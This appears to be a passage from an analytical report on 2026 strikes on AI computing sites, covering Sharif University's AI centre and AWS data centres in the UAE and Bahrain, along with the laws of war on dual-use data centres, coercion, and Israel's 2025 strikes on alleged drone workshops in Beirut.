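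Iranian accounts of the damage vary. In a video from the site, the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, said the attack had damaged the structure of one building, but in an open letter to other universities he said it had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref said the weapon was a bunker-buster, a bomb designed to penetrate buried or reinforced structures. The university had reason to stress its losses because it was asking foreign colleagues for support, and the government, being at war, had reason to stress the brutality of the attack.

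Journalists confirmed some of this on the ground. *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (Arab Times, 2026) reports that an Associated Press team visited the campus that day and that an economics professor told them all the university's web services were down. An agency photographer recorded workers clearing debris. Hearst (2026), in *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, quotes a student who worked at the AI centre as saying the strike had destroyed most of its equipment. None of this evidence comes from satellite images, which could not have shown what the servers were for.

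The main dispute is over what the servers were for. The university's president said staff at the centre had spent two years training AI models in Persian. The student said the centre was building data services for universities and had no military connection. A model that handles Persian well could also sort intercepted messages for an intelligence service, but that is only a possibility, and it applies equally to commercial chatbots.

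Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Israel said in general terms that Iran's armed forces used sites inside universities. The United States, the European Union and Britain had already imposed sanctions on Sharif, accusing it of working with organisations involved in Iran's military and nuclear activities. The most specific public claim of military use came not from the United States or Israel but from a student newsletter that had supported anti-government protests, which said the parts of the campus under attack were used for drone research. Because this claim concerns drones, it does not establish that the AI centre did military work.

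Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) goes further and says that military AI computing "may have been the intended target". It attributes this to unnamed reports and acknowledges that Israel had released no detailed evidence, so the claim deserves little weight.

Israel was much more open about the strikes on two other universities. Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* reports that Israel said it had destroyed wind tunnels, a chemistry centre and an engineering centre at Imam Hossein University, the IRGC's main military academy. Fabian's *IDF says it hit Tehran university site* reports a similar claim about Malek Ashtar University, where Israel said Iran had developed nuclear weapons components. Israel's silence about Sharif could mean that American aircraft carried out the strike, that the evidence was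 secret or weak, or that bombing a famous civilian university was harder to defend.

The silence also makes it hard to judge whether the strike was lawful. Experts told the Times that a strike on a site with both civilian and military uses is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds the expected military gain. Outsiders can estimate the harm, but they cannot compare it with a military gain that nobody has described. Amir Rashidi, an Iranian cybersecurity specialist who thought Sharif probably had some military role, objected that in Iran "everything has a dual-use function". If he is right, military use is too common to explain why the attacker chose this building.

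The strike was part of a wider pattern of attacks on Iranian academic institutions. Iran's science ministry said that at least 30 universities had been attacked, while the British Society for Middle Eastern Studies counted at least 16 damaged universities and research centres. Some attacks killed researchers. Iran's state news agency reported that an airstrike on 22 March killed Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of electrical engineering in Isfahan, and his family.

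### Drone factories and drone launches

Drones have been among Iran's main weapons in this war. The Shahed drones it fired at the Gulf normally fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch, so most are not autonomous weapons. However, the same factories could build autonomous versions.

Israel said it had struck Imam Hossein University several times to inflict "significant damage to the regime's weapons production and development capabilities". Damage to development does not necessarily reduce production. Engineers use wind tunnels to test new designs, so losing one may delay the next drone by years without slowing assembly of the current one. Even a direct hit on a factory is weaker evidence of reduced output than it seems.

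Suppose that a country assembles 400 drones a month in ten equal workshops, all of which get their engines from one plant. (These numbers are invented and are not estimates for Iran.)

| What the attacker destroys | Share of the 11 buildings | Monthly output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six workshops, and the other four carry on as before | 55% | 160 |
| Six workshops, and the other four double their hours | 55% | 320 |
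| The engine plant alone | 9% | 400 until the spare engines run out, then 0 |

Destroying six of a country's ten known drone workshops could reduce its output by 60 per cent or by only 20 per cent. If one building made all the engines, destroying it could eventually stop production unless the country could import them. An attacker can also count only the workshops it knows about. If the country had ten more that the attacker had not found, the six destroyed would be 60 per cent of the attacker's list but only 30 per cent of the total.

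Iran later used drones against Bahrain and Kuwait in June and against Bahrain again in November, nine months into the war. These launches prove that the strikes and earlier fighting had not used up its stock, but not that it was still making drones. A country with 2,000 finished drones in storage that fired 100 a month could continue for 20 months after its last factory closed.

Iran's attacks in November were far smaller than those of 1 March, but this does not show that the bombing had worked, because Iran may have been saving drones for a larger war rather than running out of them. It had also spent much of the time in between under a pause or a lull. WXXI News quotes a Tehran-based analyst who thought that Iran had waited for months to be attacked before retaliating, and was now changing its strategy.

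The results of the attacks are also a poor measure of Iranian drone production. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that their drones had hit an American radar in Bahrain on 17 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US strikes Iran as Gulf states report new attacks* also gives the American reply that defences had intercepted the drones and no equipment was damaged. If the American account is correct, it is better evidence of how well the defences around the base worked than of the state of Iranian factories.

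Estimating how much capability Iran lost would require at least its stock before the war, the number of drones it had fired or lost on the ground, and its monthly output since. Outsiders can count launches fairly well. For the other figures they depend on intelligence services, whose governments also carried out the strikes and have an interest in showing that they worked. Drone wreckage may help, because parts made after a particular raid would show that assembly had continued after it.

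### What has recovered

Sharif resumed teaching before it had repaired its buildings. Students joined classes over unreliable internet connections, and a mathematics professor gave an online lecture from his bombed classroom. Tajrishy promised to rebuild, but did not say in his letter or video whether copies of the Persian-language models had survived elsewhere. If none had, the university would have to repeat much of two years' work, though with staff who had done it before. No casualties were reported at the university.

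An attacker might look for any surviving copy of the data, which would be a reason to keep its existence secret. Tajrishy's public statement that the data is gone could be true, but a careful administrator would say the same thing if a copy existed.

Replacing the hardware will probably take longer than rebuilding the classrooms, because export controls make advanced chips hard to obtain. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much foreign AI research. The government's plans cover people as well as servers. Recorded Future, a security research company, describes an Iranian roadmap that called for 600,000 trained AI specialists by the year beginning in March 2031. The strike on Sharif did little to reduce the supply of specialists, unless more of them now leave the country.

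Iran's banks had some practice in recovering from attacks. After the cyberattack of June 2025, Bank Sepah's online banking and cash machines were largely out of service for some time. In July 2026, after another cyberattack on Iranian banks, the central bank said that measures taken since the Sepah attack had strengthened backups and data protection, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran central bank says no new disruption after banking cyberattack*. Officials said the replacement systems used a different defensive design and recovered faster. This is the central bank's own account, meant to reassure customers, but it is plausible because an organisation that has lost both its main site and its backup has a strong reason to keep a third copy.

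### Whether the strikes were coercive

Coercion needs a demand, a threat and an assurance. All three are hard to find in the cases of Sepah and Sharif. The closest to a demand is the 15-point list that the United States sent through Pakistan in March. LB.ua's *Іран відкинув пропозицію США щодо перемиря* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on CNN, says the list called on Iran to dismantle its nuclear infrastructure, limit its missile programme, stop supporting allied armed groups and recognise Israel's right to exist. That summary mentions neither AI nor drones, although a limit on missiles could be drafted to cover long-range drones. The United States also sent the list two weeks after the strike on Sepah.

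Before the strike on the AI centre at Sharif, no attacker had publicly asked the university to stop a project or admit inspectors, so Iranian officials had no public demand they could meet to save the centre. No attacker claimed the strike afterwards. If Iran's AI work was the target at all, the strike was brute force against that work rather than an attempt to coerce Iran into stopping it.

The strikes may still have been coercive in the wider war. Geopolitical Monitor treats the attack on Sepah as part of a campaign of sanctions, cyber operations and bombing against the banks that sustain the Iranian government. On this reading, striking the data centre was a way to press Tehran over other matters, partly by leaving soldiers unpaid. The pause in April came soon after the Sharif strike, but Times Higher Education's *Iran ceasefire brings hope after university attacks ‘normalised’* links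 the pause to the closure of Hormuz and the rise in oil prices. There is no good evidence that the loss of either computing centre changed Iran's position.

The tentative deal in May covered mines and tolls in the strait, the blockade, oil sanctions and enriched uranium, but its reported terms did not include AI. Trump's statement in December that he no longer needed an agreement weakened whatever assurance Iran had.

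The student from the AI centre told Hearst that the goal of the strikes seemed to be to push Iran backwards scientifically, and Asma Abdi, a researcher at the University of Exeter, said that bombing was finishing what sanctions had failed to do. Siamak Aram, an opponent of the Iranian government who teaches computer science in Pennsylvania, called the attacks on universities "a propaganda lifeline" for the government. Whether or not the student and Abdi are right about the motive, a government that believes its enemies want to keep its country permanently backward has no reason to offer to limit its research.

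Iran's own threats were closer to coercion in form. Within hours of the strike on Sepah, Iran's military said it would now target banks linked to the United States and Israel, and told people across the region to stay a kilometre away from banks. Citigroup and Standard Chartered began evacuating their Dubai offices. Two days later, a drone slightly damaged a building in Dubai's financial centre, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

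Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) reported that at the end of November Rezaei warned that Iran could attack the AI data centres American companies were developing in the region if Trump restarted the war. Because he specified what would trigger an attack, the United States knew how to avoid one. Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March, which made his threat more credible.

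## Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026

By the time Rezaei threatened American data centres in late November, Iran had damaged several and published lists of others it might attack. Most of the damage was to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which rents storage and computing power to banks, other businesses and governments. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones", far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the others. The Associated Press report *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, published by WTOP, notes that the fences, guards and alarms at these sites are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

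### The first strikes

On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, and Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* both place the strikes before dawn. But *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status log from the networking company Alkira, puts the start of the outage at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, which was 4:51 p.m. in the UAE. The before-dawn timing may come from mistaking Pacific time for local time.

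A third data centre, in Bahrain, lost power hours later. The AWS log copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) begins at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, which was morning in Bahrain but still the evening of 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. AWS said a drone had struck close to the building. Nobody outside Iran seems to know whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

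AWS confirmed the direct hits in the UAE. Its notices, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces, describe structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Two of AWS's three UAE zones were badly impaired. People there had trouble using banking and food-delivery apps, but the Associated Press described the disruption as localised and limited. Kong, a software company and AWS customer, began losing service on 1 March and had almost everything running from a backup location in the Middle East by the morning of 3 March, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

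Sources differ on Iran's reason for the attack. According to Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The Intercept reports that the aim was to highlight that role. This one-word difference could be a matter of translation, but it affects whether the attack was lawful.

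### Target lists and the April strike

On 11 March, the day a missile hit Bank Sepah in Tehran, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts six sites for IBM, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The sites included offices as well as data centres.

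On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as "legitimate targets", accusing them of supporting American intelligence, communications and AI, and told employees to leave their workplaces. Asia Society describes all 18 as American, but EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) says the list included G42, an AI company from the UAE.

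Reports date the next damage to AWS in Bahrain anywhere from 23 March to 30 April, mostly because they describe different events:

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | A second zone in Bahrain had problems, which AWS blamed on drone activity | Customer logs and press reports |
| 1 April | A strike caused a fire at a company's site in Bahrain and damaged AWS's operations | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed the fire; an unnamed source told the Financial Times about AWS |
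| 2 April | Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai | The Iranian claim |
| 30 April | AWS said recovery would take several months | AWS's own notice |

IsDown (2026) records the problem of 23 March, and W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) notes that AWS's public dashboard did not list it as a new event. The 1 April strike is better established. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, reports that the ministry did not name the company whose site was burning. IBTimes India identifies the site as the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecommunications company, which hosts equipment linked to AWS. If that is correct, Iran hit a Bahraini company's building to hurt an American company, or perhaps to hurt both companies.

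*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article reprinted by Egypt Independent, mentions an attack on 30 April, but that date is probably wrong. *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB, gives 30 April as the date of an AWS status update, and Kong had already declared an indefinite outage on 2 April. AWS later said that losing a second Bahrain zone in April took the whole region offline. That zone may have partly recovered after 23 March and then failed permanently.

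### The missile claim in July

On 21 July, after fighting had resumed, the Guards said they had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain and destroyed it. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran called this retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was under construction. The Guards also justified the attack on Telegram by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

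Amazon declined to comment, and the American and Bahraini governments did not confirm the strike at the time. Two weeks later, CNN reported that satellite images showed extensive damage to the AWS site. This supports the claim that Iran had hit it, but the images, as CNN describes them, do not show when the damage occurred, and earlier attacks had already damaged AWS in Bahrain. The AWS region had already been offline for more than three months, so the outage is not evidence of a new strike, and a successful strike would have had little effect on customers.

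### What Amazon lost

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate for repairs in Bahrain. On 2 March it expected them to take "many hours", then at least a day, and by the next day it would not give a time. In April it said they would take several months. On 15 September, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027 and said it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. Sentivel still listed major outages in both countries in mid-November.

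Some of this delay came from later attacks. Even so, AWS took half a year to establish what it had lost, and it owned the equipment. An attacker looking at photographs of the roof would have known much less. Automated records could also be wrong. Pingoru's log marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, when the region was offline. In March AWS had said that the third UAE zone was working normally, but its September notice lists that zone as affected without explaining why.

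Availability zones protect well against accidents because accidents in separate places are mostly unrelated. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of a long failure in a given year, the chance of losing two or more that year would be about 1 in 3,400. Those odds don't apply to attacks, because an enemy that can hit one zone can try to hit the next. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

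After the first strike, AWS began advising customers to move, so most had left before the region failed. Damaging one zone and then waiting a month would therefore have been a poor way for Iran to delete a particular military model.

### What Iran could have known about military use

The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and the military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models, which run partly on AWS, in its attacks on Iran. None of this shows that military work ran on the servers Iran hit.

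Some evidence suggests that sensitive work ran elsewhere. Just Security notes that American rules require cloud companies to keep the military's data inside the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. Amazon and Microsoft also run separate cloud regions for the Pentagon, and Microsoft's are in Iowa and Virginia. But running an AI model close to the troops who need it reduces delay. Just Security thinks that if American forces used the Gulf sites at all, they were more likely to run AI there than to store files.

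Iran was poorly placed to find out what military work, if any, the data centres supported. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs, and that work can move between sites. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the companies may not know exactly what a data centre supports. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew of any American or Israeli military work at the sites, so Iran could have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken either military.

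Iran probably learned little more from the strikes about whether the servers did military work. A visible slowdown in American operations after 1 March would have suggested that the servers mattered, but there is no public evidence of one. The servers may have done no military work, or engineers may have quickly moved any military work they did elsewhere. There is also no public evidence that the strikes weakened American military AI, though they may have had secret effects.

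RUSI suggests other motives that would apply even if the data centres had no military use. Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurt companies that drive the American stock market, or make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Georgia Tech's article suggests that the buildings may have been targets of convenience, since they are large, fragile and without air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. RUSI nevertheless thinks the UAE strikes were very likely deliberate, because these drones can hit something as big as a data centre. Both explanations may be right, since an attacker can deliberately choose an easy target.

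### The law on data centres that serve civilians and soldiers

The laws of war bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on targeting, but customary law contains similar rules. A Just Security article applies these customary rules in three steps.

The attacker must first establish that the building is a military objective. The building must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage. A data centre that processes intelligence or runs targeting software for a force in the war would meet the first condition. Its owner's contract with the Pentagon would not be enough, because the building itself must make the contribution. Past use is not enough either, so a site that trained a model before the war but no longer works on it for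 the military is not a target merely because soldiers now use the model.

Under the prevailing view, which is also the position in the Pentagon's manual, an attacker must treat a building as civilian if its status is in doubt. The wording on Iranian television matters because a state must identify a data centre's military role before it attacks, and cannot lawfully bomb one to find out. If Iran meant that it already knew the role and wanted to highlight it, the legal question would be what evidence it had.

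The second step is proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. When a building holds both military and civilian servers, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it. If American forces were using the Amazon sites, Iran would therefore have a stronger defence under the American interpretation than under the Red Cross's.

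Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as property, so it is unclear how lost data should be weighed when judging proportionality. An attacker may disregard inconvenience, such as people in Dubai being unable to open their banking apps, but must count a foreseeable loss of medical services that would injure or kill patients. If the military has backups and can carry on from another site, destroying a data centre brings less advantage and so justifies less civilian harm.

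The attacker must take feasible precautions, such as choosing a method that does less damage. In the Red Cross's view, this could mean a cyber operation against particular servers instead of a drone that sets the building on fire. Defending governments also have a duty, where feasible, to keep military computing away from civilian services. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained units that can be placed away from its commercial sites.

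In a March analysis for Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt concluded that there was too little public evidence for a firm verdict on whether the strikes were lawful. The strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and none was planned. The July attack looks harder to defend. Its target was part of an Amazon cloud region that had been out of service since April, so it could hardly have been contributing to American operations. Iran would have needed evidence that Amazon was about to restore it for military use. Retaliating for Darkhovin would not make the target a military objective.

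### Whom Iran was trying to influence

Iran changed its audience and its demands during the year:

| Act | Main audience | Demand | Could the audience comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March strikes | Unclear | None beforehand | No |
| 11 March list of 29 sites | Companies | None stated | Only by guessing |
| 31 March warning to 18 companies | Companies and their staff | That staff leave; by implication, that companies stop helping the American military | Staff could leave; companies had almost no time |
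| 21 July missile claim | Washington | By implication, no more strikes like Darkhovin | Yes, in future |
| October warning | Gulf governments, investment funds and firms | No money, land or energy for AI companies that help Iran's enemies | Mostly, at great cost |
| Late-November threat | Washington | Do not restart the war | Yes, if it knew what counted |

The March lists threatened companies without saying clearly how they could avoid attack. A company on the list of 29 sites might have ended its military contracts, but Iran had not said that this would be enough and could not easily have verified it. The warning of 31 March came closer to a demand, but Iran struck in Bahrain the next day, which left no time for companies to change their conduct. The names from that list reported by Georgia Tech, Asia Society and TechSpot do not include Amazon, the company whose operations were damaged.

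Publishing a list of targets costs a state almost nothing, worries many companies at once, and lets the state present any later hit as a threat carried out. If Iran could hit only two of the 29 listed sites, each would face a risk of about 7 per cent, but the owners of all 29 would have to consider evacuating staff and buying more insurance. The drawback is that no single owner has a strong reason to give in, particularly if it expects Iran to attack anyway.

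In April Iran threatened Stargate UAE by name. The project is the first phase of a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Naming it put more pressure on identifiable companies and on the Emirati government. It also put Iran's reputation at risk, because everyone could see whether it carried out the threat. Construction continued, and EnterpriseAM's account of the strikes up to late October records no attack on the site.

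Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, made the clearest demand in October. He told governments, funds and firms in the region to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI or data companies that aided attacks on Iran, and announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those that did. Iran could check compliance fairly well, since land deals and large investments are hard to hide. But Ghalibaf did not say which companies he meant, and Iran could always add more. He also gave little assurance that complying would bring safety. Iran had also attacked its neighbours' refineries and oil exports, so it would still have had many targets in a country that gave up its AI plans.

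Rezaei addressed his threat mainly to Washington, but its condition was imprecise. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reports that Iran would act if the White House ordered fresh strikes, while IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* describes the trigger as a resumption of the war. The difference matters because American forces had continued to strike Iran occasionally in raids that Washington called limited or defensive, and it is unclear whether another such raid would meet the condition. Rezaei did not name any sites.

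He also exaggerated what Iran could do, predicting an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. About six analysts consulted by CNN disagreed, according to a Romanian report, Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. They thought that sustained attacks could seriously damage Gulf economies, but that global networks would keep working and the American economy would be largely spared. The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 data centres, and traffic can take many routes around a damaged one. But a threat can work without causing a depression, because American companies and their investors stand to lose billions of dollars in the Gulf and can lobby the White House.

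### What companies and governments did next

The attacks most clearly affected AWS's existing customers, most of whom moved their work out of Bahrain. In September the software company Elastic stopped offering the region for new projects. Elastic's *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026) told customers to assume that Bahrain would be unavailable for the foreseeable future. The attacks plainly caused these decisions, since the service no longer worked.

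The attacks' effect on new investment is much harder to see. EnterpriseAM reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. Stargate UAE was due to deliver its first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. Some projects were late, but a worldwide shortage of parts and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could explain much of the delay.

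Companies may be more cautious than these announcements suggest. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, said that the boards of several international developers had become warier of investing further. Finishing a half-built data centre is easier than approving a new one, so the attacks could have their largest effect on projects that nobody has announced. Gok also warned against treating the war as the main influence, because investors doubted whether the Gulf would find enough customers for this computing power. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement allied with Iran, have also attacked Saudi Arabia, which makes the effect of the strikes on Amazon even harder to isolate.

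Insurance costs rose sharply, and the rise is linked fairly directly to the attacks. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects because of recent events and that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks. An attacker can therefore raise the cost of data centres it never hits. Iran might also raise costs by threatening the cables that connect data centres to the rest of the world. *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, listed these cables among the things at risk if the United States attacked again.

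The UAE is reconsidering the design of its AI campus, which was to have five gigawatts of capacity on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Reuters connects the revision to the Iranian attacks. Officials are considering a network of sites across the country instead. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report, adds that underground and blast-resistant buildings are under discussion. The new plan was not final in October and would not change Stargate's first phase.

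This is close to the opposite of what Ghalibaf demanded. If the UAE split the campus into ten equal sites, an attack that destroyed one would remove half a gigawatt instead of threatening the whole. Iran would need more weapons to do the same damage, which would weaken its later threats. But scattered and reinforced sites cost more to build and run, so Iran could make the Gulf's AI plans less profitable even if it persuaded no government to abandon them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf even before the war, said the economics now looked more challenging or at least more uncertain.

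American policy did not move towards withdrawal either. In July the Trump administration allowed G42, its cloud business and American companies in the UAE to obtain advanced chips without export licences. The administration had been negotiating AI deals with the UAE since 2025, so the timing does not show that it was responding to Iran. But the exemption meant that the American stake in these sites was growing while Iran was threatening them.

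Emily Harding, an analyst at CSIS, proposed in March that the United States treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, and respond to the first such attack with decisive force. She also proposed that the government share more intelligence with companies and act as a backup insurer. A promise to retaliate might have added little against Iran, which was already at war with the United States when it hit Amazon's data centres. It could matter more in peacetime, when a rival might otherwise expect Washington to leave the owner and its insurers to deal with the damage.

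## Israel's strikes on drone workshops in Lebanon and the dispute over inspection

Iran's threats in the Gulf put pressure on governments over data centres that foreign companies owned. Israel had earlier put pressure on Lebanon's government over alleged drone workshops, which that government controlled even less. On the evening of 5 June 2025, Israel bombed buildings in Dahiyeh, the southern suburbs of Beirut, and said that Hezbollah, an armed group and political party backed by Iran, was making drones in underground workshops beneath them. Israel nevertheless held the Lebanese state responsible.

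Nobody has shown that the drones were autonomous weapons. *Israel strikes alleged Hezbollah drone production and storage facilities in Lebanon* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2025), from a Washington think tank, describes an Israeli graphic suggesting that the sites made the Sayyad-107. The Sayyad-107 is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle before diving onto its target, with a range of about 100 kilometres and a five-kilogram warhead. Israel does not seem to have claimed that the drone chose its own targets. The case is useful mainly because a system for inspecting suspected workshops already existed when Israel attacked.

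### The ceasefire committee

Hezbollah began firing into Israel in October 2023 in support of Hamas, and the fighting became a full-scale war in September 2024. A ceasefire took effect on 27 November 2024. The French and American ambassadors sent its text to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 29 November 2024* (de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield, 2024). The ceasefire agreement requires Lebanon to control all arms production in the country and to dismantle unauthorised factories, "starting with" the area south of the Litani River, which is about 30 kilometres from the Israeli border. Israel must not carry out offensive operations in Lebanon, though both states keep their right of self-defence.

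A committee known as the Mechanism monitors these commitments. The United States chairs it, the UN peacekeeping force UNIFIL hosts it, and the other members are France, Israel and Lebanon. A state that suspects a violation reports it to the committee and UNIFIL. In practice the committee can then ask the Lebanese army to search the site and report back. The text leaves the procedures to the committee, sets no deadline for a search, and does not cover what happens if Israel disbelieves the result.

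The United States reportedly gave Israel further promises in an unpublished side letter. The Times of Israel's *Full text* (2024) repeats an Israeli television report that the letter let Israel act against violations at any time in southern Lebanon, but elsewhere, including Beirut, only if the Lebanese army was unable or unwilling to deal with them. If that report is right, what the army offered to do on 5 June matters a great deal, because it bears on whether that condition was met.

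### The evening of 5 June

Avichay Adraee, the Israeli army's Arabic-language spokesman, began posting warnings at 8:36 p.m. on the eve of the Muslim holiday Eid al-Adha. Small warning strikes started at about 9:23 and the heavy strikes at 10:15. At 10:32 Adraee warned residents of Ain Qana, a town in southern Lebanon, and a little over an hour later Israel hit what it called another drone workshop there.

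OCHA (2025), the UN's humanitarian office, reported no deaths and three injuries in Ain Qana. *Israel says no calm in Beirut until Hezbollah is disarmed* (Prentis, 2025) describes a flattened row of residential buildings in Beirut, at least eight storeys high, and notes that Israel had provided no evidence of drone factories. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), a Hezbollah official denied that there were any drone factories at the targeted locations. Observers could not settle the dispute from the rubble, because a collapsed block looks much the same whether or not its basement held an assembly line.

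The raid was the fourth on Beirut's outskirts since the ceasefire. According to the Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (United Nations, 2025), Israel said the first raid, on 28 March, also hit a drone site, one used for storage.

### Whether anyone inspected the buildings

Earlier on the day of the raid, Israel had asked about a destroyed building complex in Mrayjeh, in the southern suburbs. A Lebanese military official quoted in LBCI's *Lebanese military official to AFP* (2025) said soldiers surveyed it before the raid and reported through the committee that it held no weapons. Israel did not bomb it that night.

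The Lebanese army says it learned from Adraee's public warning about the buildings Israel did bomb, and that Israel refused its request to search them. The Associated Press could not immediately reach the Israeli army for comment.

Lebanese accounts differ on what the soldiers did next. One army official told the Associated Press that they moved away from the sites. The official who spoke to AFP said they tried to reach the first building, but the warning strikes stopped them. The army's statement, *The LAF command condemns the ongoing assaults by the Israeli enemy* (Lebanese Armed Forces, 2025), says patrols went to several sites despite Israel's refusal. Shafaq News' *Israeli airstrikes target Beirut's southern suburbs* (2025) reports that troops entered several buildings and withdrew when the strikes began. These accounts may describe different patrols. The offer to inspect is fairly well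 supported, but there is no good evidence that anyone completed a search of the buildings Israel hit.

Israeli officials gave the broadcaster KAN a different account, which is reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel warned Lebanese gov't of Hezbollah strikes in Beirut* (2025). They claimed that Israel had told Lebanon a week earlier that it meant to hit the drone unit's infrastructure, and that Lebanon did nothing. Both sides could be telling the truth if Israel named the unit but not the addresses, because soldiers cannot search a building nobody has identified. The army's complaint is much weaker if Israel did give the addresses.

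UN bodies do not settle the dispute. UNIFIL's spokesman, quoted in L'Orient Today's *Israeli strikes on southern suburb a ‘dangerous development,’ UNIFIL warns* (2025), was "not aware of any contact" between Lebanon and the committee, but added that such contact was outside UNIFIL's mandate. The Secretary-General's report quotes both governments without endorsing either account. UNSCOL (2025), the office of the UN's special coordinator, said only that established mechanisms were available to all sides. The United States, which chairs the committee, knew of the strike in advance and reportedly had no objection.

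A thorough search would have been difficult that evening anyway. The army had 47 minutes between the first public warning and the first warning strikes. Three days later, it took about an hour and three-quarters to dig for an underground workshop at a single site. Israel would therefore have had to postpone the raid to accept the offer, and it may have feared that Hezbollah would use the delay to empty the buildings.

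### What the evacuation warnings signalled

Adraee's posts included maps of the buildings. *IDF strikes underground Hezbollah drone factories in Beirut after evacuation warning* (Fabian, 2025) quotes the instructions to move at least 300 metres away in Beirut and 500 in Ain Qana. The maps and instructions signalled that Israel would confine the attack to the marked buildings and wanted the people inside to leave. Sending this signal meant giving up some military advantage, because anyone working in a basement also had more than an hour and a half to get out before the heavy strikes, perhaps with drone parts or design files, though not with large machines.

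The warnings frightened people well beyond the buildings. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers about 28 hectares, and thousands of people fled through gridlocked streets. Most of them presumably had no say over where Hezbollah built drones. The warnings probably saved lives, but they also increased the pressure on the government.

The warnings gave residents instructions for surviving the raid but set no condition the Lebanese government could meet to prevent it. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, came closer to making a coercive demand the next day. In AFP's *Israel minister warns of more Lebanon strikes if Hezbollah not disarmed* (2025), he said there would be "no calm in Beirut" without security for Israel, and that Israel would keep acting "with great force" if Lebanon did not do what was required. AFP took this as a demand to disarm Hezbollah, a far larger task than closing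 a few workshops. The implied assurance was calm in return for security, but Israel would decide when it was secure.

Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, accused Israel of using the raid to send a message to Washington, with his country as the "mailbox". The United States was negotiating with Iran and had told Israel not to attack Iran in the meantime. If Aoun was right, Lebanon could have done little to satisfy Israel.

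### Inspection under threat

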